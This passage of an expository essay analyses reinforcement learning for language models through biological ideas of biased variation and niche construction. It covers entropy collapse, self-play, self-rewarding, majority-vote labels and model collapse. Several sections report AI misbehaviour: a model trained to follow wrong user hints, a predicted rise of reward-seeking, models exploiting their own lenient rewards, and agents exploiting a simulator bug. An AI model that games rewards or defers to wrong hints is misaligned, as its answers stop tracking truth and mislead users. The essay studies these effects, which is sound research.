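Yue and colleagues also examined distillation, in which a network trains on another model's answers. A Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the written reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k they tried. Its training data included solutions that it would rarely or never have written itself. This fits the idea that the network's own attempts were the bottleneck, but distillation changes both the source of the answers and the training method, from reinforcement to imitation. Data-swapping experiments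 can separate the two effects.

### Losing entropy

As training concentrates probability on a few answers, the network explores less. Researchers measure this with policy entropy:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is zero when a network always gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally probable. In language models, entropy often falls steeply early in training, a drop researchers call entropy collapse.

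Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out when this happens. For a small update of size η to a policy with one logit per answer, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)(r(a) − r̄))

When the network's already probable answers also earn above-average rewards, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that rewarding probable answers makes the policy more peaked, while rewarding improbable ones flattens it.

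The three-answer example shows how much the starting policy matters. Based on the probabilities in the table, one update of size 1 lowers entropy by about 0.049 in the first network and 0.008 in the second. Under the same reward function, the first network therefore loses nearly 6 times as much entropy, and it also started with less (0.66 against 1.09).

Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve relates entropy to performance R on the test problems. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) gives it as

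R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, a network gains performance by giving up entropy, and when entropy reaches zero performance stops at b − a. *LightReasoner* (2025) adds that pretrained models with more entropy at the start tend to do better after reinforcement learning. The curve describes runs without measures to preserve entropy, so it isn't a law that every method has to obey.

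The covariance rule is also less exact for real models, which make a long series of choices, each depending on the text so far. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate is distorted because it treats these different contexts as equivalent.

Lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing in a trained model's abilities. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which blocks updates at the words that contribute most to the covariance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that Clip-Cov slowed collapse but did not prevent every case. One run did well early, but then its answers became much shorter. Without Clip-Cov, one network kept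 its entropy but its accuracy zigzagged. In other runs low entropy accompanied real improvement, so it is not always harmful. The paper recommends reading entropy together with results on held-out problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe collapse consistently came with a worse match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

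### Traits that the reward does not target

A reward function that scores only correctness can still change how polite a network is, how long its answers are or how readily it agrees with people. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this "hitchhiking" and describe it with the Price equation. If s is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, the trait's frequency changes in one update by

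ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where ω is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The equation's second term, for changes in the trait values themselves, is zero here, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the network writes it. The second term matters for traits inside the network, such as a pattern of activity that represents a concept, since an update can change how the network represents it.

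Soubki and colleagues first used a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's hidden quality. Answers could also have a trait that the reward function did not use, and the researchers varied how common this trait was and how closely it correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when it correlated with high quality and less common when it correlated with low quality. A trait that none of the answers had could not spread, even if it would have correlated strongly with quality.

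They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, such as "Another person suggested D." The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and they rewarded only correct answers. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each. They measured how far the model followed hints by testing it on 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checking whether its answer changed with the hint. When at least half the hints in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test.

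The equation closely tracked these changes. This agreement checks the estimates but does not test a theory, because the equation is an identity and ω can only be measured after the update. The language-model experiment is good evidence that a simple reward can favour a trait nobody wanted, but it varied the accuracy of the hints, which the researchers controlled, and not the network's starting habits. The toy policy is better evidence about the network's role, because its reward function stayed fixed while the initial frequency of the trait varied.

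In a paper published by Apollo Research on 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aimed to identify the separate pressures behind such changes. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies arguments about training that have mostly been qualitative, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

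The policy gradient gives a rough idea why. Suppose there are N kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which the network uses with probability p. A general strategy, which the network uses with probability q, works equally well on all of them. Every update on a random task reinforces the general strategy, but only one in N reinforces any given trick. The general strategy therefore gets the larger push at first if qN is greater than p, so a strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many kinds of task. *Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a more detailed toy model, finds a similar trade-off. When reward-seeking starts out rarer, more diverse training can still make it dominant, and the boundary of the region where it dominates is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

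In this account, the designers choose N and the network supplies p and q. A developer would have to know both to predict the result.

### When the rewards are random

Random rewards are an unusually direct test of whether the network itself gives its training a direction. If rewards are unrelated to the answers, every answer has the same expected reward, so r(a) − r̄ and the policy gradient both average zero. The direction of any consistent change must then come from something other than the rewards.

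Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with spurious rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Spurious rewards often failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to reason by writing computer code, without running it. Answers that used code were more accurate than its others, and training raised their share from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent, even when the rewards were spurious.

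Part of the explanation is clipping, which GRPO and related methods use to stop an update from rewarding further change once an answer's probability has moved too far from its earlier value. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its reinforcement stops. A word at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The upper limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with random rewards and under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy, while the lower limit, on choices that training is making less probable, raises it. Both effects depend on language models putting most of their probability on a few choices at each step.

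Critics argue that random rewards may have improved scores by bringing out remembered answers instead of better reasoning. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH-500 problems word for word after seeing only the first 60 per cent of the text, which suggests that the problems were in their original training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

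This is a serious objection to the claim that random rewards teach mathematics, but a much weaker one to the claim that the network's existing tendencies gave training its direction. The Qwen model had both the remembered answers and the habit of writing code before the run began, and the random rewards favoured neither. The designers chose the clipping rule, but what it amplified depended on the network.

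### One-way steps or an added direction?

Laland and his co-authors accepted that reciprocal causation would be only "repeated bouts" of one-way causation if development introduced no novelty and gave selection no direction. Reinforcement learning on a fixed list of problems could be described this way. The reward function ranks the answers, the update follows the ranking, and the next round repeats this with a slightly different network. Anyone with the starting parameters, the problems, the reward function and the random numbers could calculate the whole run.

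The last point is a weak argument, since a complete description of worms and soil might also let someone calculate what happens next. The problems and the reward function would have to be enough for that calculation on their own, and they are not. In the three-answer example, the reward function ranks the best answer first, but training moves the first network away from it. A policy produces some answers far more often than others, and the policy gradient makes this imbalance worse by reinforcing common answers more.

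A defender of the one-way description has a better reply, which is that if a network gives the best answer 1 per cent of the time, this is largely because of earlier training on human text that didn't depend on the network. On this view, the uneven variation is just the result of an earlier one-way stage, and reinforcement learning amplifies it.

This is partly right. Over a network's whole history, much of the direction that the policy adds to reinforcement learning goes back to its first stage of training, when it learned to predict the next word of human writing. But that writing was not chosen to produce that direction. This training might leave one network inclined to reason in code and another not, and neither inclination was selected for its effect on later rewards. Biologists who think developmental bias matters make the same argument about the stickleback. Its tendency to lose the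 pelvis in a particular way also has an evolutionary history, but it still helps explain why separate populations changed in the same way.

Chance also causes differences that the earlier text does not explain. The first network in the example has about a 15 per cent chance of producing the best answer at least once in its first 16 attempts, so two copies of it with different random numbers may receive different early updates. A small early difference can then grow, because reinforcing an answer makes it more common and so easier to reinforce again. Researchers could measure how much of a trait is due to chance by repeating the training from the same starting parameters.

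The network also contributes through the way an update spreads, which is probably its closest parallel to development in an animal. When training reinforces an answer to one problem, shared parameters determine how the answers to all the others change. Two networks could give the same answers with the same probabilities, receive the same scores and still change differently, for reasons that don't depend on the reward function.

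Most of this is biased variation rather than niche construction. If the problems and the rule are fixed, a correct answer stays correct after any number of updates. Changes in the network affect which problems it can learn from, and the group average affects how strongly a given success counts, but neither makes a wrong answer correct. In this respect, such a run resembles the stickleback's evolution more than the earthworm's, although an important difference is that each update also changes the bias in the variation available to the next.

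## Self-play, self-set tasks and self-assigned rewards

Some training methods let a network shape more of its own training than reinforcement learning on a fixed list of problems does. In self-play, the network supplies its own opponent, so the same move can win or lose depending on what the network has learned. Some language models write their own problems, and some grade their own answers. The more of the training signal a network supplies, the more the result depends on the parts it can't influence.

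### Supplying the opponent

In self-play, a network plays against itself or its earlier versions. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017. Its predecessor AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but AlphaZero became superhuman without them (*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, 2026).

For each position, AlphaZero's network estimated how promising every legal move was and who would win. A search program used these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then shifted the network's estimates towards the moves the search preferred and the actual result of the game. The updated network played both sides of the next games.

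The network therefore helped to supply the positions, the opponent and the targets. It had no influence over the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner. Even under these fixed rules, a crude attack may win before the opponent has learned to defend, then lose a thousand updates later. The result changes because the rest of the network's behaviour has changed, which makes this a perturbation.

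A policy trained only against its latest copy can cycle through strategies without improving. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win earning 1 and a loss −1. Against a copy of itself, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so the update makes paper more common. Once paper is the most common move, scissors does best, and after that rock. If each version learned the perfect reply to the one before, the first would always play rock, the second paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again, and the cycle would continue indefinitely. The fourth version would be no better than the first, even though each version beat its predecessor in every game.

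Training against a pool of past opponents helps. Suppose that each new version learns the best reply to all the earlier versions together, and repeats the last move when replies are equally good. After an initial rock, the next 3 versions play paper, then 6 play scissors, 9 play rock, 12 play paper, and so on. Each run is longer than the last because it has more history to outweigh. After 60 runs, the pool contains 34 per cent rock, 32 per cent paper and 33 per cent scissors, which is close to the equal mixture that no opponent can exploit. The latest version is still easy to beat, so a developer has to keep the pool or train a network to imitate its average. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that average play converges in this way in every two-player game with finitely many options where one side's gain is the other's loss.

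Developers often train a network against older versions of itself as well as the current one. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played 80 per cent of its games against its current version and 20 per cent against older ones. Stored opponents are a form of ecological inheritance, because they still affect which moves win after the network has changed.

Coevolving predators and prey form a similar loop, but they have separate genes, so a mutation in one doesn't change the other until selection acts. In self-play the same parameters usually control both sides, so each update changes both at once. Competition within a species is a closer analogy. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate. When one type becomes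 common, the type that beats it spreads, so their frequencies cycle.

Even when feedback is strong, a network's starting habits affect the outcome of training only in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules alone determine the mixture of moves that no opponent can exploit, and the starting habits affect only how the network gets there. But suppose two copies of a network drive towards each other, and each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right. If the policy starts by keeping left 60 per cent of the time, left earns 0.6 on average and right earns 0.4, so the policy learns to always keep left. Under the same reward function, a policy that starts by keeping left 40 per cent of the time learns to always keep right.

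### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

A network can also change an opponent's situation by moving objects. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent.

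After that, the hiders earned 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for straying too far from the play area, but they earned no reward for touching a box or a ramp. In the main experiments, the agents on both teams all shared one set of parameters.

| Episodes so far | New behaviour | What it changed for the other team |
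|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run | Each side has a moving opponent |
| About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together as a shelter | Chasing no longer works |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelter | Walls no longer protect |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | Seekers can't bring a ramp to the shelter |
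| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | Moving the ramps is not enough |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build | No box is left to ride |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding, whether or not the agent was touching the ground.

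The reward function was the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why hiders came to lock ramps. A full explanation has to include that seekers had learned to climb them. This is the same kind of explanation as tracing a peacock's tail to peahens' preferences.

Every game began with a new arrangement of objects, so shelters did not accumulate, and only the network's parameters lasted from one game to the next. A shelter affected later games only because the hiders had learned to build another. Shelters therefore persisted by being rebuilt, like a spider's web, rather than by staying in place, like a beaver's dam.

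The network could not influence the physics, the reward function or the supply of objects, and these seem to have set most of the direction of its learning. The sequence of stages was fairly robust as long as the designers randomised the environment. When they removed the walls, only four stages appeared, and when they also limited each team to one agent, only two did. Six stages also appeared when each agent had its own parameters, though training took more games. So the agents created the pressure for each new stage, while the simulated world largely determined which responses could succeed. Baker and colleagues think that no further stages will appear in this version of the game.

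The experiment also shows that reward is a poor measure of how behavior has changed. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to stop seekers from riding boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. In a game between two learners, scores can also stay steady while both sides change a great deal.

### Writing the problems

People still chose the game in hide-and-seek, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, left most of that choice to a language model. As the proposer, the model wrote a short Python program and an input for it, and Python ran the program to find the output. As the solver, the same model then had to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fitted a set of examples. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged,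 and they say the model could have started without it.

The solver earned 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depended on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded:

reward = 1 − r̄, or 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1

The aim was to favour problems that were neither trivial nor impossible. With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns 7/8, one that it gets right four times earns 1/2, and one that it never solves earns nothing. If the solver's chance of success on each attempt is p, the proposer's average reward is therefore

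1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

| Solver's chance of success | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer earns the most reward for a problem that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. If the solver improves until it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the same problem earns the proposer less than a sixth as much. This is a perturbation for the proposer that comes entirely from the network, since the problem and the reward formula have stayed the same. The solver's reward for a given answer to a given problem does not shift in this way, because Python's check gives the same result whatever else the network has learned.

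The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on human-written coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. The model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although the method trained it only on code. Comparable models trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

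The gains depended heavily on the starting network. Qwen's general 7-billion-parameter model began 3.6 points ahead of the code model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points behind it. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2. Better networks may have written better problems, learned more from each problem, or both, and these comparisons cannot separate the two effects.

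The "Zero" in the title of Zhao and colleagues' paper refers only to training problems. The models had already learned from human text, and people chose the three types of task and the reward formula. Most importantly, the network could choose which programs to study but not what they returned. Zhao and colleagues also used Python to reject any program that crashed, called certain risky packages or gave different outputs when run twice.

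### Problems without an outside answer

R-Zero, a related system, has no program to supply the right answers. It starts with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) explains that R-Zero trains them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's repeated attempts at a question give the same answer, and it loses reward for repeating itself. The solver then treats its own most common answer as correct.

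This gives the network control over both the question and the answer. It also makes the challenger's reward a less reliable measure of useful difficulty. A solver's answers may split evenly because the question is hard, or because it is ambiguous or has no answer.

A training curve in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), whose code builds on R-Zero's, shows a sign of the feedback loop between challenger and solver. The challenger trained for 5 steps and the solver for the next 10, in repeated cycles. The solver's accuracy reward fell sharply each time it received a new set of questions. The paper attributes this to harder questions. Partial memorisation of the old questions could also explain some of the drop, since the solver would then score lower on new questions even if they were no harder.

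Many systems have followed, and they differ mainly in what they take from outside. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several. Agent0 gives the solver tools and rewards questions that make the solver use them, but still takes the majority answer as correct. SPICE draws both its questions and its reference answers from documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on a search environment, where a stronger solver can still learn from questions that need several linked searches. *Beyond Uncertainty* keeps R-Zero's reward for uncertainty and adds one for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. *J-Zero* (2026) takes the least from outside, since it trains a judge inside the loop along with the challenger and the solver.

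Researchers also disagree about whether to reward difficulty. *Dr. Free* (2026) argues that agents which learn to search do not need such a reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer based on the direction in which a problem would move the solver. It compares the gradient from a proposed problem with the gradient from a set of reference problems, and the reward depends on the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For coding, the reference problems are a fixed outside set with known solutions, which the proposer does not see.

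A difficulty reward favours any problem at the right level, so the network's habits largely determine the subject matter of its problems and therefore what it gets better at. With CompassPlay, the outside problems determine which direction counts as progress, and the network only has to find problems that move it in that direction.

### Grading the answers

A network can also grade its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write several answers to each prompt and then judge them. They paired better answers with worse ones and trained the model to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The updated model then wrote and judged the next set of answers. After three rounds, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had become better at judging answers, and it ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version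 of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions.

AlpacaEval's grades come from another language model, which may give high scores to some of the same qualities that the training reinforced. Success also varied by subject. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, where a persuasive answer can still be wrong.

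For questions with short answers, a vote among the model's own answers can replace the judge. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and used the most common answer as the label. Answers that matched the label received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. They trained the model directly on test questions without showing it the correct answers.

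Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 31.1 to 54.9 per cent on average across four tests. This model could recite many problems from one of those tests, MATH-500, so remembered answers may explain part of the gain there. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gained 8.2 points on average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

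The trained models also did better than a majority vote among the original model's answers. On one set of problems, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote before training. This can happen because the vote is repeated as the model changes. Improving on one problem can make the majority answer to another problem correct, and that answer then serves as a better label.

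Under this reward, the group's answers determine which answer training treats as correct. In ordinary GRPO, the other attempts only change how strongly an update favours a correct answer. Here their perturbation is much stronger, because they can reverse the ranking, so that a correct answer earns 0 when most of the other attempts are wrong.

### When the majority is wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a majority vote can be wrong. The sample may be unlucky, which more votes can correct. Or the model may be more likely to give a wrong answer than the right one, and then more votes make a wrong result more likely.

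| Chance that one answer is right | 5 votes | 15 votes | 63 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 5% |

The votes don't show which row applies. Judged by votes alone, a model that gives the same wrong answer 95 per cent of the time looks more reliable than one that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time.

Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why wrong labels may do little harm. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer, which served as the label, was correct on only 37 per cent of the problems, but 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them did not match the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0, an outcome Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

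This measure overstates the quality of the rewards. Suppose that out of 64 answers, 11 agree on the same wrong number, 2 are right and the other 51 are wrong in other ways. The common answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0, which is correct for the 51, so 80 per cent of the rewards are accurate. But the average reward is 11/64, or 0.17, so the common wrong answer scores 0.83 above average and the right answer scores 0.17 below it. The update therefore makes the common wrong answer more probable and treats the right one no better than the other wrong ones.

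*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens if such updates continue. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy for one round, given a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy, multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by a constant that doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the constant is 2, a majority answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 57, 73, 84 and 91 per cent over four rounds. Real updates go only part of the way to the best policy, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability tends to 1.

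He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as rewards based on the true answers. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy on separate test problems fell. Changing the settings delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward, its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in its existing answer.

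The collapse also stops the learning that might have reversed it, because a group of identical answers gives GRPO no signal.

Other ways of rewarding confidence failed differently, each producing a habit the designers did not intend. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because each additional word lowers the total probability. Rewarding low entropy per word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

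### Why agreement sometimes helps

The same study found that rewarding agreement is fairly safe when the problem set is small. Training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. Small sets changed the parameters less, so training could make a few answers certain without altering much else. This may be why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small tests, saw so little collapse.

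More surprisingly, training on wrong labels could still help with other problems. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in its wrong answers, yet it improved on two separate tests. Training had made it give its most likely answer more often in general, which helps wherever that answer is right.

The outcome therefore depends on how well a network's confidence matched the truth before the run. He and colleagues compared seven models under settings that caused rapid collapse, and the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. People supplied the same problems and rule in every run, so the differences came from the networks, although those differences reflect earlier training.

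Majority votes are also least reliable on hard problems, where a network has most to learn. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. It gives more weight to answers that pass a check with outside tools. *TRUER* (2026) corrects the votes with a second model, trained on separate problems with known answers to recognise when the majority is wrong and a minority is right. Both methods restore some of the outside information that voting had removed.

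A network can sometimes check its own work if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target and then judge whether their own expressions did so. The judgements became less accurate at around step 200, apparently because the model had begun to exploit its own leniency, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving. He and colleagues class this reward as external. That is generous, since the network still judges its own answers, although arithmetic constrains those judgements more than a vote does.

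### Checking the problems or checking the answers

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default in self-play when either the filter on the training data or the link between reward and reality fails. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which matters more, using a version of Absolute Zero in which the solver predicts what a program will print. They set the filter to admit either nearly everything or only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Separately, they varied whether the solver's reward depended on the true output or on agreement with its other answers.

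They repeated the experiment with a very simple programming language whose programs always return a single whole number. The table gives the solver's accuracy, as a range where runs rewarded the proposer differently.

| Filter on problems | Basis of the solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
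| Off | True output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, the solver learned almost as much when rewarded for agreement as when rewarded for matching the true outputs. Every Python run without the filter collapsed. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as the order in which Python stored items, so even a reward based on the true output became uninformative. When the reward was agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps the gap between its agreement and its accuracy was close to the maximum.

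Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is the more important of the two. But in the simple language, rewards based on the true output kept accuracy near its starting level even without a filter, because every program that ran had one definite result. The filter is necessary where a network can write problems that have no definite answer, which includes most realistic settings. The filter is itself an outside check, since the network can't change whether a program runs.

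Using an outside check in only one place can do harm. When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, basing the proposer's reward on the true outputs made the solver collapse faster, because the proposer wrote cleaner problems, which are easier to agree on.

When the filter let in just 5 per cent of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate problems of the same type collapsed only when the filter let in 40 per cent. A broader average of tests still looked normal even then, so a developer who watched only that average would have noticed the problem very late.

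### Keeping what works in an environment

A network's votes and judgements may drift because the network itself produces them, so another option is to let the consequences of its actions select the training data. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model access to a simulated network of computers. The model explored, listed strategies for freeing storage space, and wrote code to carry them out. Only the steps from attempts that gained space went into the training data. After about 4,500 records, a new version of the model trained on the successes (plus 500 examples from elsewhere, to limit forgetting) and replaced the old one.

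In one series of 13 versions, each trained on nearly all the successes so far, most of the improvement came in the first round of training. In separate tests, the original model gained about 5,200 megabytes per run and the second version about 18,100. The next ten versions averaged between 19,900 and 26,100, with wide margins of error, and the last reached about 25,600. Progress after the first round was slow and uneven, but performance did not collapse.

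The comparison with natural selection is closer here than in most training. Behaviour persists if it has a certain effect on its surroundings. That effect can outlast the attempt, because the model kept working in the same simulated network until it had taken all the available space or broken the system. Space that one attempt frees is no longer there for the next, so the model changes which strategies will succeed, which is a form of perturbation with some ecological inheritance.

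Dodgson and colleagues go further and say that their system has no reward or proxy for success, so there is none to exploit. This isn't convincing, because their prompt told the model to find and free space, and they decided that storage would stand for survival. A filter that keeps successful attempts and discards the others works like a reward of 1 or 0. The model's survival also didn't depend on the result, since the researchers trained the next version and started a new system whenever the old one broke.

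The method removes the network's control over the grade, because code either frees space or doesn't, however confident the model is. But the network still determines which strategies it tries, and every step in a successful attempt gets equal credit. A pointless habit that often accompanies success can therefore be reinforced along with the steps that caused it.

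## Training later models on the outputs of earlier ones

When Dodgson and colleagues' model found a way to free storage space, the record of its success went into the training data for the next version. This can also happen unintentionally, when the public text that companies gather for a new model includes some that older models wrote. Such text may count as ecological inheritance.

Text generated by an earlier network affects a later one in two ways. It determines which predictions score well in training, and it gives the later network the earlier one's habits to copy. Soil processed by earthworms has only the first kind of effect, since it changes which worms do well but worms don't copy their traits from it. Dairy farming is a closer parallel, because children learned the practice from their parents and the practice also changed selection on their genes.

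### Is the later model a descendant?

Causation is reciprocal only if the effects come back to whatever started them. Suppose one company's model writes a million web pages and another company's model trains on them. The first model has changed conditions for the second, as beavers do for the fish in their pond. Laland, Matthews and Feldman's criteria allow the affected organism to be different from the one that made the change, so this could still count as niche construction. But it wouldn't show that a network had shaped its own training.

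Even one company's successive models may share no parameters. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) start each generation from new random parameters, so text is all it gets from its predecessors. Other researchers start each model from the previous one's parameters. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, knew of no leading model, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had started it from its predecessor's parameters.

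A new flagship model is usually not a descendant of the old one in its parameters, though it can inherit a trait, such as frequent use of a certain phrase, by learning from text the old one wrote. It is safest to say which model wrote the text, which model learned from it, and what the two have in common.

### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The simplest version of this loop replaces the neural network with a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which has only two parameters, a mean and a variance. Each round draws 100 numbers from the latest curve, fits a new curve to them, and then discards the numbers.

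Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the curve, sets the variance to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean always lies at least as close to the numbers, in this sense, as the true mean does, so the estimate is too small, on average by a factor of 99/100. The shortfall compounds. After k generations the expected variance is

0.99ᵏ × the original variance

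which is about 37 per cent of the original after 100 generations.

The usual correction is to divide by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant across generations. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in individual chains still shrinks to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors is usually less than 1. For example, a rise of 20 per cent followed by a fall of 20 per cent leaves 96 per cent of the original variance. The average across chains stays constant because a few chains have very large variances.

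| Estimate of the variance | Average of all chains after 100 generations | Median chain after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 100 (maximum likelihood) | 37% | 13% |
| Divide by 99 (corrected) | 100% | 36% |

The mean also drifts. With the corrected estimate, its average squared distance from the starting point grows by a hundredth of the original variance each generation, so after 100 generations it equals the original variance.

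Apart from the small bias of maximum likelihood, the process is random drift, which favours no outcome over another. Geneticists use much the same mathematics for a gene variant in a small population. In a simple model of text that only counts words, drift removes the rare ones. Suresh and colleagues give the chance that a word has vanished as roughly exp(−λg), where λ is the number of times it occurred in the original text and g falls from 1 in the first generation to about 0.17 in the tenth. After ten generations, the chance is 84 per cent for a word that occurred once, 18 per cent for one that occurred ten times, and negligible for one that occurred a hundred times.

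### From church towers to jackrabbits

Language models can also degrade when they train on the outputs of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, models lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, their distribution looks little like the original and often has much less variance.

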